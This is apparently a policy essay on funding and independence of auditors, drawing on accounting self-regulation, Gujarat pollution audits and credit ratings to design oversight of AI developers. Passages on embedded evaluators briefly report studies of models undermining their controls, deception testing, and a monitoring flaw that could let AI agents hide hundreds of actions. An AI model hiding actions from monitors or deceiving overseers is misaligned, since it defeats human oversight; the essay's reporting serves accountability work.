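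From January 2001, if the Ethics Division deferred a case against a partner, the section required the firm to protect the public in the meantime. The firm could choose to dismiss or retire the partner, remove the partner from public company audits, or put the partner under extra supervision. The POB and the section told GAO that any of these options would effectively end a partner's career. However, a partner who moved to a firm outside the section was not subject to any of them. By the end of March 2002, only three cases had reached this stage. One firm had chosen removal, another had chosen supervision, and the third had not yet decided.

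Only state boards of accountancy could take away an accountant's licence, and accountants dominated those too. *Who's Watching The Watchdogs?* (Montgomery, Heavner and colleagues, 2002), a report for the State PIRGs, a network of consumer advocacy groups, found that 80% of board members were accountants. It also cites a Washington Post study which found that the AICPA had acted in fewer than a fifth of the cases in which the SEC had taken disciplinary action. The second figure is more damaging, because the government had already investigated those cases.

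### The dispute over money

In December 1999, weeks before the PwC announcement, the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the POB to check whether member firms of the SEC Practice Section were obeying the independence rules. The POB agreed and began preparing. On 3 May 2000 the section told the POB that it would not pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary and the board's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years".

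A month later the SEC and the Big 5 agreed that the POB should carry out a more limited set of reviews, but these never took place either. By January 2002 the firms had neither handed over the documents the POB had requested in July 2001 nor signed a confidentiality agreement. This time the obstacle was that the POB had no power to make a firm hand over its files, and a secure budget would not have given it that power.

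Meanwhile, the POB and the profession negotiated a formal charter from December 1999 to February 2001. The Panel had said that the POB must have sole authority over its budget and that the profession must be obliged to pay. The final charter instead capped the budget at $5.2 million a year, adjusted for inflation. According to the POB, the idea for the cap came from the AICPA and one or more of the Big 5. The SEC's chief accountant told GAO that at least one large firm was reluctant to fund the independence reviews, and that SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had accepted the cap to get the firms to agree to any charter at all.

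The cap was more than 50% above the POB's recurring costs, so it would not have hampered the board's routine work. But special studies brought the total budget for fiscal year 2000 to within about $700,000 of the new cap, and another large investigation could have exceeded it. The AICPA replied that the charter guaranteed "no strings" funding and forbade the section to withhold money once the POB had consulted it on the budget. The SEC read the charter as requiring the section's approval for special projects and for any spending above the cap. The POB closed about a year later, before the disagreement was resolved.

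### What the Panel asked for and what it got

The Panel reported in August 2000 that the profession's bodies had too few public members, no common leadership and poor communication with the SEC, and that the public saw their discipline as slow and ineffective. It tried to improve the system rather than replace it, mainly by strengthening the POB. It did not seek a law to protect disciplinary files because it doubted that Congress would pass one.

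In May 2002, GAO reported what had happened to the recommendations. The information it collected from the profession was mostly current through September 2001.

| What the Panel recommended | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The POB sets its own budget and the profession must pay | The charter capped the budget at $5.2 million |
| The POB oversees the writing of auditing standards | The charter gave it this power |
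| The POB oversees the writing of independence rules | It gained oversight of one rule-making board, which closed in July 2001, but not of the AICPA's ethics committee |
| The POB approves appointments to the main committees | The AICPA agreed to consult it, and to seek its consent only for the chairs |
| Reviewers treat the POB as their primary client | The AICPA refused |
| Peer reviews focus on risky audits, with yearly checks on the largest firms | The section ran a pilot and planned to adopt the changes in 2002 |
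| The profession makes its quality control standards more specific | A task force leaned towards adding detail to a guide instead |
| Firms restrict partners whose ethics cases are on hold | The section adopted this in January 2001 |
| The SEC requires every auditor of a public company to undergo peer review | The SEC had not done so |

The AICPA's chairman wrote to GAO that the profession had adopted "most, if not substantively all" of the recommendations addressed to it. He had a point about the number adopted, and the transfer of oversight over auditing standards was a real concession. But the profession was much more willing to change its procedures than to give up control of appointments, the POB's budget, or whom the reviewers answered to. GAO concluded that the system was still fragmented and poorly coordinated, and that its discipline was widely seen as ineffective. GAO had been blunter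 in a letter two weeks earlier, *Accounting Profession* (2002), which called self-regulation "broken", blamed the SEC for failing to supervise it properly, and asked Congress for a new body with compulsory fees.

### The case for the old system

Even in the paper that called for replacing the system, the POB maintained that the early peer reviews had led to major improvements at large and small firms. By the POB's count, the Peer Review Committee had made firms bring in an outside consultant 137 times since 1978, for example to check accounts before they were issued, and had ordered oversight of a firm's internal monitoring 476 times. In December 2001 a panel of the section expelled a small practice that had received an adverse report and then failed to make the changes it had promised.

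For years, the SEC's annual reports stated that peer review and the inquiry committee helped firms maintain and improve their quality controls. The SEC deliberately left that sentence out from 1999 onwards. GAO had also found in 1996 that most firms had effective quality control programmes, but it based this finding on the results of the peer reviews themselves.

Better evidence came after the system had ended. In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005), Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that audit firms gained clients after clean peer review reports and lost clients after modified or adverse ones. Companies evidently thought the reports were informative about a firm's quality, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reviewers simply did each other favours.

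The finding has less bearing on the Big 5, which audited most of the biggest companies. Clients had no difference to react to among PwC, Andersen and Ernst & Young, which all received clean reports in the programme's last two cycles. The only modified report that the POB described for one of the 13 largest firms went to McGladrey & Pullen, which was not among the Big 5. Peer review may have been good at separating careful small firms from careless ones while providing almost no information about the Big 5.

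### Enron and the end of the POB

Enron's collapse in late 2001 made these problems a national issue, but it is weaker evidence against the system than it appeared at the time. A clean peer review concerned a firm's quality controls as a whole and gave no assurance about any single audit. A tougher inspector might also have missed Enron, since any inspector can examine only a sample of audits. Enron's failure also involved its directors and the accounting rules, not only its auditor. The case against self-regulation rests on events that did not depend on Enron: the refusal to pay in May 2000, the cap, the missing documents, the clean report on PwC, and an ethics process that routinely waited years. Enron changed the politics. In August 2000 neither the POB nor the Panel had thought Congress was likely to create a regulator by law, but by early 2002 several bills were in circulation.

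The SEC's new chairman, Harvey Pitt, tried to act first. Pitt was a lawyer who had represented the AICPA and the Big 5, as Montgomery and colleagues note. Between 4 December 2001 and 17 January 2002, he met privately several times with the Big 5's chief executives about a new oversight body. The POB asked to take part, and the AICPA assured the POB that it would have a say. On 17 January, a few hours before Pitt announced the plan, the AICPA's president told Bowsher that the plan did not include the POB.

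Three days later the POB voted unanimously to dissolve itself. Bowsher compared the decision to an auditor resigning from a client after a fundamental disagreement. The board believed that staying on would mislead the public into thinking somebody was still overseeing the profession, and would imply approval of Pitt's plan. The AICPA objected, fairly, that the public needed oversight during the transition, although the POB's staff did continue the work under a temporary arrangement. The board closed on 1 May 2002.

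The SEC published its detailed proposal in June. A new private Public Accountability Board (PAB) would inspect large audit firms every year, in place of peer review every three years. It would hold its disciplinary proceedings in public and could fine or suspend accountants. The SEC wanted compulsory membership for auditors of public companies, fees from those auditors and their clients, and a board on which people from outside the profession could make all the significant disciplinary decisions. It planned to do this under its existing powers in case Congress failed to act, and invited comments until 3 September.

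Congress acted before the comment period ended. In late June the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to an accounting fraud of almost $4 billion, and on 30 July President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. Unlike the Ethics Division, the new board could demand documents and testimony from the firms it regulated and keep its investigative files confidential and privileged. GAO had thought a private body of this kind could work but preferred a government one, partly because it doubted that the SEC had the capacity to supervise a private one. The SEC had lost about 40% of its staff between 1998 and 2001.

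## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed who inspects audit firms, but companies still pay for their own audits. The Act also moved the hiring decision from managers to a committee of independent directors, so that the people who prepare the accounts do not choose who checks them. The White House Accord has no such rule, so the executives in charge of a developer's safety controls could choose the auditor.

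"Who pays" is shorthand for four separate powers:

- **Choosing the auditor.** A developer with this power can look for an auditor who is lenient, or who lacks the skill to find much.
- **Setting the fee.** A low fee buys a shallow audit even from an honest auditor.
- **Dismissing the auditor.** Declining to renew a contract works as well as ending one early.
- **Controlling publication.** A developer that can cut or delay a report can keep a finding from the public however honest the auditor was.

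Payment does little harm without these powers. National banks pay for their own supervision, but a bank cannot replace an examiner who annoys it.

### The conflict of interest and the usual reply

The case against auditee-pays rests on four premises:

1. A developer usually gains more from a favourable report than from an accurate but unfavourable one.
2. The developer decides who gets the next contract.
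3. The auditor wants that contract, or one from another developer that has heard how the last audit went.
4. People who read the report cannot easily tell whether the auditor was lenient.

If all four are true, the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. Even an honest auditor may be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

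Defenders of auditee-pays reply that a lenient auditor also has a lot to lose. If it is exposed, its reputation will be ruined, victims may sue, and the government may take its licence. This is a good reply when exposure is likely. Suppose leniency would earn an auditor $3 million in future profit, and exposure would cost it $30 million. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. An auditor who overlooks an unmonitored cluster may face a much smaller chance, because the cluster may never cause an incident that leads anyone to investigate.

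Concern for their reputation can also make auditors more lenient. The companies that left audit firms after bad peer reviews needed investors to believe their accounts, so they had a reason to want a rigorous auditor. But a developer that commissions an audit mainly to honour the Accord may prefer an auditor known for being easy.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of these claims comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

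The scheme had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

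Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
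3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

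Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut the chance of a false reading by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. This improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones.

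Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest reading. An honest audit of an AI developer would have less effect if nobody could penalise the developer for what the audit revealed.

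The experiment cannot show which of the four changes worked, because every plant under the new system got all four. Auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer drop them, because somebody might check their work, because the fee now covered the laboratory work, or because they could earn bonuses for accuracy. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed more groups, such as plants with assigned auditors but no back-checks. They found some evidence that the bonuses helped, but it did not come from random assignment.

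Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on one another. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no back-checks, and plants would still seek out auditors known for leniency if auditors were not assigned to them. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, so a legislator who copied only the random assignment could not cite Gujarat as proof that it would work.

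Under the old system, the plants' auditors faced rotation and could lose their certification, but they still filed false reports on a large scale. Nobody routinely repeated their measurements, so they were unlikely to lose it. An overseer of AI developers' auditors might have the same weakness if it only read the auditors' files. It could instead repeat a random sample of their tests, for example by searching for unmonitored clusters at a developer whose auditor had reported none.

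Another limit is that around three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that. Better incentives for auditors do not stop companies from avoiding audits altogether.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies are a harder test than Gujarat's auditors, which were cheap local firms with little reputation to protect, because investors around the world rely on the agencies' judgments of bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the 1970s the big agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, an arrangement called issuer-pays.

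Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were on average lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

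A general improvement in bond quality cannot explain this, since it would have affected both agencies. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency gains most from being generous. That pattern fits a conflict of interest better than the possibility that S&P learned more about companies once they became its customers and had good reason to rate them higher.

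Later research supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings from an agency that charges issuers with those from one that charges investors. Ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. A slightly generous rating is much less serious than an invented pollution reading, so reputation may well limit how much an auditor will distort its findings, but it evidently does not remove the bias.

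### Remedies and their main objections

**Assigned auditors.** If the auditing body assigned auditors, developers could not choose a lenient one. But AI auditors are not interchangeable. Any certified firm in Gujarat was supposed to be able to measure sulphur dioxide, whereas a group that studies whether models deceive their developers may know little about protecting model weights from spies. The body could draw at random from the auditors qualified for each task, but for some tasks only one or two may qualify, in which case the draw would change very little.

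**Pooled fees.** *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the auditors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. The fund would grow with the industry, and it would start through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But companies might stop paying if they disliked the work they were about to fund, a risk illustrated by the Public Oversight Board's experience in May 2000. A pool would therefore need a legal duty to contribute, as would any levy for the overseeing body. The pool would also have to choose the auditors, as this one would, because an auditor picked by a developer still has a reason to please that developer.

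An auditor whose term the developer can neither shorten nor renew doesn't need to please the developer to keep its contract. Koivula and Tlaie favour rotating auditors after a set period, as Britain requires for listed companies. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation for US auditors around the time of Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress did not adopt it. The objection is that new auditors know the least about the developer. An auditor who needs a year to learn the developer's systems might have to leave soon after becoming good at the job.

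Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions for consulting as well as for its audits, and US law now restricts what else an auditor can sell to a company it audits. A similar rule for AI would stop an auditor from judging safety tools that it had sold to the developer. But many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them make their living from such tools, so a strict ban could leave very few auditors. The auditor would also still depend on the developer for the audit fee, which may be large enough to bias it even without any consulting.

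**Caps on revenue from one client.** An auditor that earns most of its income from one developer can hardly afford to lose that client. Capping each client at 15% of revenue would make any one of them dispensable. But an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would then need at least seven clients, and only six companies have signed the Accord. It would have to find other customers, who might be less demanding, or remain too small to audit a large developer properly.

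### Insurance in place of a hired auditor

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, proposes a more radical change. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance, instead of letting them hire their own verifiers as the FRONTIER Act would. Insurers would then assess the risk, and would lose their own money if they underestimated it.

The developer would still choose the insurer and pay the premium, but an insurer that is too lenient charges too little and then has to pay the claims, whereas a lenient auditor usually loses nothing when it is wrong. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the developer, or to hire someone who will, and to charge more if it finds a cluster of machines that nobody is monitoring.

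The main weakness is that an insurer bears losses only up to its policy limit. With a $5 billion limit, it would lose the same amount in a $5 billion accident as in a $200 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to pay for precautions that only reduce losses above $5 billion. But frontier AI laws are mostly meant to prevent the largest catastrophes. A higher limit would help only while insurers had the money to pay, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims everywhere at once.

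Koivula and Tlaie also see insurance as a useful incentive but warn that the systemic, global nature of AI risk makes it hard to arrange. They add that it depends on strong liability law, since an insurer loses nothing from harm that the developer never has to pay for. Insurance would also do little to get findings published. An insurer needs to know about the unmonitored cluster to set its price, but it doesn't need to tell the public. Compulsory insurance looks more useful as an addition to independent audits than as a replacement for them.

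### What the embedded evaluators agreed to

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced one with METR and three other groups on 16 November. All of these evaluators work at the developer's invitation.

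| Arrangement | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
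| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
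| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the inner workings of models | OpenAI may redact confidential information; its own researchers are the main audience |

**Payment.** Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot with OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR has historically relied on donations and not charged developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Goodfire's position is more commercial. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Even without a sale, a company that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to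 judge the result independently.

**Selection and renewal.** Transluce refuses a fee but is still not fully independent, because it needs access as much as a commercial auditor needs income. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI still controls the terms of the next, which creates the conflict of interest described above, with access in place of the fee.

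Transluce has some protection. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

**Access to staff.** In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole programme, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. If OpenAI employees whom the company has not approved in advance approach Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026),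 Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The restriction on staff matters because employees often tell an auditor where to look. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a cluster went unmonitored for a month. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Checking hearsay before publishing it is reasonable, but here the company under examination does the checking. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale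 researchers think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Some redactions are necessary. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, they found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from it. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed the flaw would have been reckless. But according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Readers of the summary could not judge how much was missing.

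The November agreements are better in this respect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement, and Transluce has a similar right. METR had already shown how easily an auditor can make such a disclosure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. An auditing body could require every public report to include that statement or say that the auditor cannot make it.

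Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the public may learn least about the models that carry the most risk. Redacting technical details would protect most trade secrets without hiding whether a model had behaved badly.

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to postpone publication. Its September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before a report comes out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw, but a company could also use this time to hold back an embarrassing report until after it had released the model. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish whether or not it has been fixed. An auditing body could set a similar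 deadline and decide for itself whether to grant an extension.

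## How the body itself is funded

An auditing body that can overrule a developer on the choice of auditor or the timing of a report needs an income that the developer cannot cut. The accountants' Public Oversight Board never had one, because the profession it oversaw paid its costs and capped its budget. Funding the body is a separate problem from paying the auditors, since the body could have a secure income while every auditor it licensed still depended on a developer's fee.

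### Four tests for a source of money

Four questions expose most of the weaknesses in a funding source:

1. **Can a payer withhold the money?** If so, the body has to ask before each investigation whether it can afford to anger that payer.
2. **Does any payer dominate?** Losing a small contributor is a nuisance, but losing one that supplies 40% of the budget is a crisis.
3. **Who approves the total?** Whoever does can starve the body, or let it spend too freely.
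4. **Does the money grow with the work?** A fixed sum buys less and less oversight of an industry that keeps expanding.

| Source | Can a payer withhold? | Does one payer dominate? | Who approves the total? | Does it grow with the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dues | Yes | Probably, if the industry has few firms | In practice, the payers | Only if the payers agree |
| Compulsory levy | Not lawfully | Depends on the number of payers and the formula | Usually a supervisor | Yes, if the law allows it |
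| Government appropriation | Yes | Yes, the government is the only payer | The legislature | Only if legislators vote for more |
| Fines | Not lawfully, but offenders can appeal | In a year with one huge case | Nobody | It grows with the misconduct found |
| Philanthropy | Yes, when a grant ends | Usually | The donors | Only if the donors choose |

Fines are the least suitable of these. A body that keeps its fines earns more by finding more violations, and a year of good behaviour leaves it short of money. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act removes this incentive by sending the PCAOB's penalties to scholarships for accounting students. Recovering the cost of a case from the losing side is more defensible but still hard to budget for. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), sets aside £5 million for case costs after recoveries, but warns that the actual figure can differ significantly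 in a year with large awards.

Philanthropy suits an evaluator such as METR, which can choose what to study and stop if its funding ends. It suits a body with legal duties much less well, because that body can't do either, and critics would soon cite the donors' opinions about AI to attack its decisions. The one real advantage of appropriations is that no developer pays, so none can withhold money from the body. But developers can still lobby the legislators who vote on its budget.

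A compulsory levy is therefore the best general option, though a badly designed one can still fail the tests on dominance and growth. The PCAOB has charged a compulsory levy for more than two decades.

### From budget to invoice at the PCAOB

US public companies, and more recently securities brokers, pay most of the PCAOB's costs through what the law calls an accounting support fee. The board and the SEC follow four steps to collect it each year.

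**Budget.** The board began work on its 2026 budget in March 2025 by sending the SEC an account of its programmes and outlook. The SEC replied with general guidance, the board drew up a preliminary budget, and SEC staff examined it in a series of meetings, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The SEC responded with a "passback" letter on 26 November, and the board adopted a final budget at an open meeting on 19 December.

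The SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million and a fee of $306.0 million on 22 January 2026, three weeks into the budget year (SEC, 2026). By law, the fee cannot exceed the expenses the board may recover through it. If the board takes in more than its budget, it must hold the surplus in escrow and use it to reduce the next year's fee.

**Allocation.** Of the $306.0 million, companies owed $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million. The board divides each amount with a simple formula:

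*fee = budget × the payer's share of the base*

Here "budget" means the part that the group of payers has to cover, and "base" means whatever the law uses to measure their size. For companies, the base is the average market value of their shares over the previous calendar year. A company with 1% of the combined value of all paying companies would therefore have owed about $2.8 million for 2026. The PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* exempts companies worth $75 million or less and investment funds worth $500 million or less. It counts larger funds at a tenth of their value. Brokers pay in proportion to their net capital.

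**Collection.** A company has 30 days to pay its invoice, after which it owes interest at 6% a year. More seriously, no registered audit firm may sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company with an overdue fee. A company that needs the opinion for an SEC filing can get one extension of up to 15 business days. After 90 days the board may report the company to the SEC, since federal law requires companies to pay.

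A company can dispute its bill within 60 days, but only on the grounds that the board put it in the wrong class or miscalculated the bill. Its auditor can keep signing audit opinions while the board considers the dispute. Enforcement is lighter than the rules suggest, since the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* lets an auditor rely solely on the company's own statement that it has paid. An auditor with doubts can check the board's published list of companies that are up to date on their payments.

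This formula puts most of the cost on large companies without making the board depend on any one of them. When the first bills went out, Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that the board would notify over 8,500 companies. Just under two-thirds would owe $1,000 or less, while the top 1,000 would owe 87% of the total, an average of less than 0.1% each.

The fee does not fully protect the board from budget disputes in Washington. The White House budget office treats the PCAOB as subject to automatic federal spending cuts, even though its money comes from companies and brokers. For 2026 the board had to hold back 5.7% of its budget, or $20.6 million. It lost nothing overall because it got back $22.8 million withheld in 2025, and the difference went towards reducing the fee. The SEC also sent its passback letter late because it had no appropriation in October and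 early November 2025. A government shutdown could likewise delay an AI overseer's budget, even with a guaranteed levy, if it closed the supervisor that had to approve it.

### The plan to charge auditors as well

The Public Accountability Board that the SEC proposed in June 2002 would have charged both audit firms and their clients, with the clients becoming "adjunct members" of the board. The SEC wanted the clients' money so that the board would not depend on the accounting profession. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, had told the Senate that the profession should not fund the new body at all.

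Each audit firm would also have paid separately for its own inspection, which the SEC thought might cost more than $1 million for a large firm. The SEC considered it wrong to make smaller or competing firms share that cost. Charging for each inspection makes income rise automatically with the work. But it also gives firms a financial reason to resist longer inspections, and they can accuse the inspectors of overcharging. Under the system Congress chose instead, audit firms pay registration and annual fees. An early version of the PCAOB's rules, which the SEC later published with amendments, subtracted these fees from the budget before dividing the rest among companies.

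The penalty for non-payment would have been harsher than the PCAOB's, which falls on the company that owes the money. An audit firm that did not pay would have lost its good standing after a public warning, and the SEC would then have rejected the accounts of every company the firm was auditing. So a company could have paid its own fee on time and still been unable to file acceptable accounts. The SEC might also have found the penalty too destructive to use against one of the Big 5.

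### Britain's voluntary levy

The FRC regulates auditors, accountants and actuaries, and much of its work resembles the PCAOB's, but it has no statutory levy. The FRC (2026) set a budget of £73.3 million for 2026–27, up 1.4% from the year before. This includes £5.7 million for a separate board that approves international accounting standards for British use. Audit and accountancy groups contribute £42.0 million, or 57%. Companies and other organisations that prepare accounts contribute £25.2 million, and insurers, pension schemes and actuaries contribute £4.0 million. Reserves and small fees cover the rest.

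The FRC raises this money under arrangements it made at the government's request, and the payers have no statutory duty to contribute. If the arrangements become unworkable, a minister can impose a statutory levy for many of the FRC's functions, so a payer that refuses risks bringing in a compulsory charge. This threat makes the British system more secure than the American profession's old dues, provided the minister would carry it out.

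The levy on companies also uses a different formula. The rate per million pounds of market value falls steeply with size, from £20.06 in the lowest band above the minimum fee to less than 5p in the highest. A listed company worth £10 billion pays £76,932. Under the same bands, one worth £100 billion would pay about £84,000, or 9% more, whereas under the PCAOB's formula it would pay ten times as much as the smaller company. Britain's method prevents any one company from providing most of the levy, but smaller companies pay much more relative to their size.

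In its submission to a government-commissioned review, *Review of the Financial Reporting Council by Sir John Kingman* (2018), the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), which the FRC oversees, stated that it and the audit firms it licenses were together the FRC's largest single source of funding. Kingman's final report, *Financial Reporting Council* (2018), made 83 recommendations and proposed replacing the FRC with an independent regulator created by statute. According to Mondaq's *FRC publishes final report of the Kingman Review*, Kingman held that the new regulator should not rely on voluntary funding and asked the government for a statutory levy. Tax Research UK's *The Kingman review largely fails on reform to the structure of audit* (2018) records that he thought statutory recognition and funding would make the new body more robust.

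Eight years later the voluntary system is still in place. The government dropped its audit reform bill in January 2026. Mondaq's *Audit reform government abandons plans to consult on reforms* lists three reasons: prioritising economic growth and lighter burdens on business, the progress made since 2018, and a lack of parliamentary time. The minister still promised to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing" when time allowed, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill*. The FRC called this commitment "welcome news", according to Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026). But the King's Speech in May, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not mention audit reform, as Mondaq's *King's Speech* (2026) notes. Letters released in November show that the Treasury has also decided to keep the regulation of actuaries voluntary and contractual,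 according to Wraight's *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge* (2026).

The FRC's record shows that a voluntary levy can bring in a steady income when the government has a reserve power to compel payment. It is much harder to tell whether the FRC has ever softened a decision to please those who pay it. The six companies that signed the White House Accord could set up a voluntary fund for an AI overseer now, but no official has a reserve power to make them keep paying.

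### When the largest payer objects

Suppose an AI overseer collects a $200 million budget from six developers in proportion to their spending on computing. Staff account for about 75% of the PCAOB's budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. If the AI overseer spent the same share on staff, it would have $150 million for them, enough for 150 engineers at the $1 million a year each that Thomas assumes.

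| Developer | Share of the base | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $80 million |
| B | 25% | $50 million |
| C | 15% | $30 million |
| D | 10% | $20 million |
| E | 6% | $12 million |
| F | 4% | $8 million |

Developer A objects when the overseer starts to investigate an auditor that approved the developer's monitoring without noticing that it left out a cluster of machines.

If the levy is voluntary, Developer A can respond to an investigation by withholding its $80 million, which leaves the overseer with $120 million. The overseer must then cut its work by 40% or persuade the other five developers to raise their contributions by two-thirds. They might agree because the investigation could embarrass a rival, but they would also have learned how to stop an investigation of their own. Developer A may even be able to apply this pressure without refusing to pay, by asking before the investigation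 opens whether the overseer really needs $200 million this year.

If the levy is compulsory, A still owes $80 million. Interest at the PCAOB's rate would add $4.8 million over a year, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford, so the law would need a stronger penalty. The law could copy the PCAOB's rule and forbid any licensed auditor to sign a favourable report on a developer with an overdue fee. The penalty would also have to work fairly quickly, because the other five developers' $120 million would run the overseer at full strength for only about seven months. The overseer would be wise to keep a reserve for the same reason.

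Developer A would also keep a strong interest in reducing the budget. For every $10 million the supervisor cut, A would save $4 million and F would save $400,000. Even a company that cannot lawfully refuse to pay may therefore spend heavily on lobbying for a smaller overseer.

The law could limit any one developer to 25% of the total. Developers A and B would then pay $50 million each, and the remaining four would pay $100 million between them instead of $70 million. That would make the overseer less dependent on A, but the smallest developers would subsidise the largest one. With only six payers, no formula can spread the funding as widely as the PCAOB's, which comes from thousands.

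### A levy on computing

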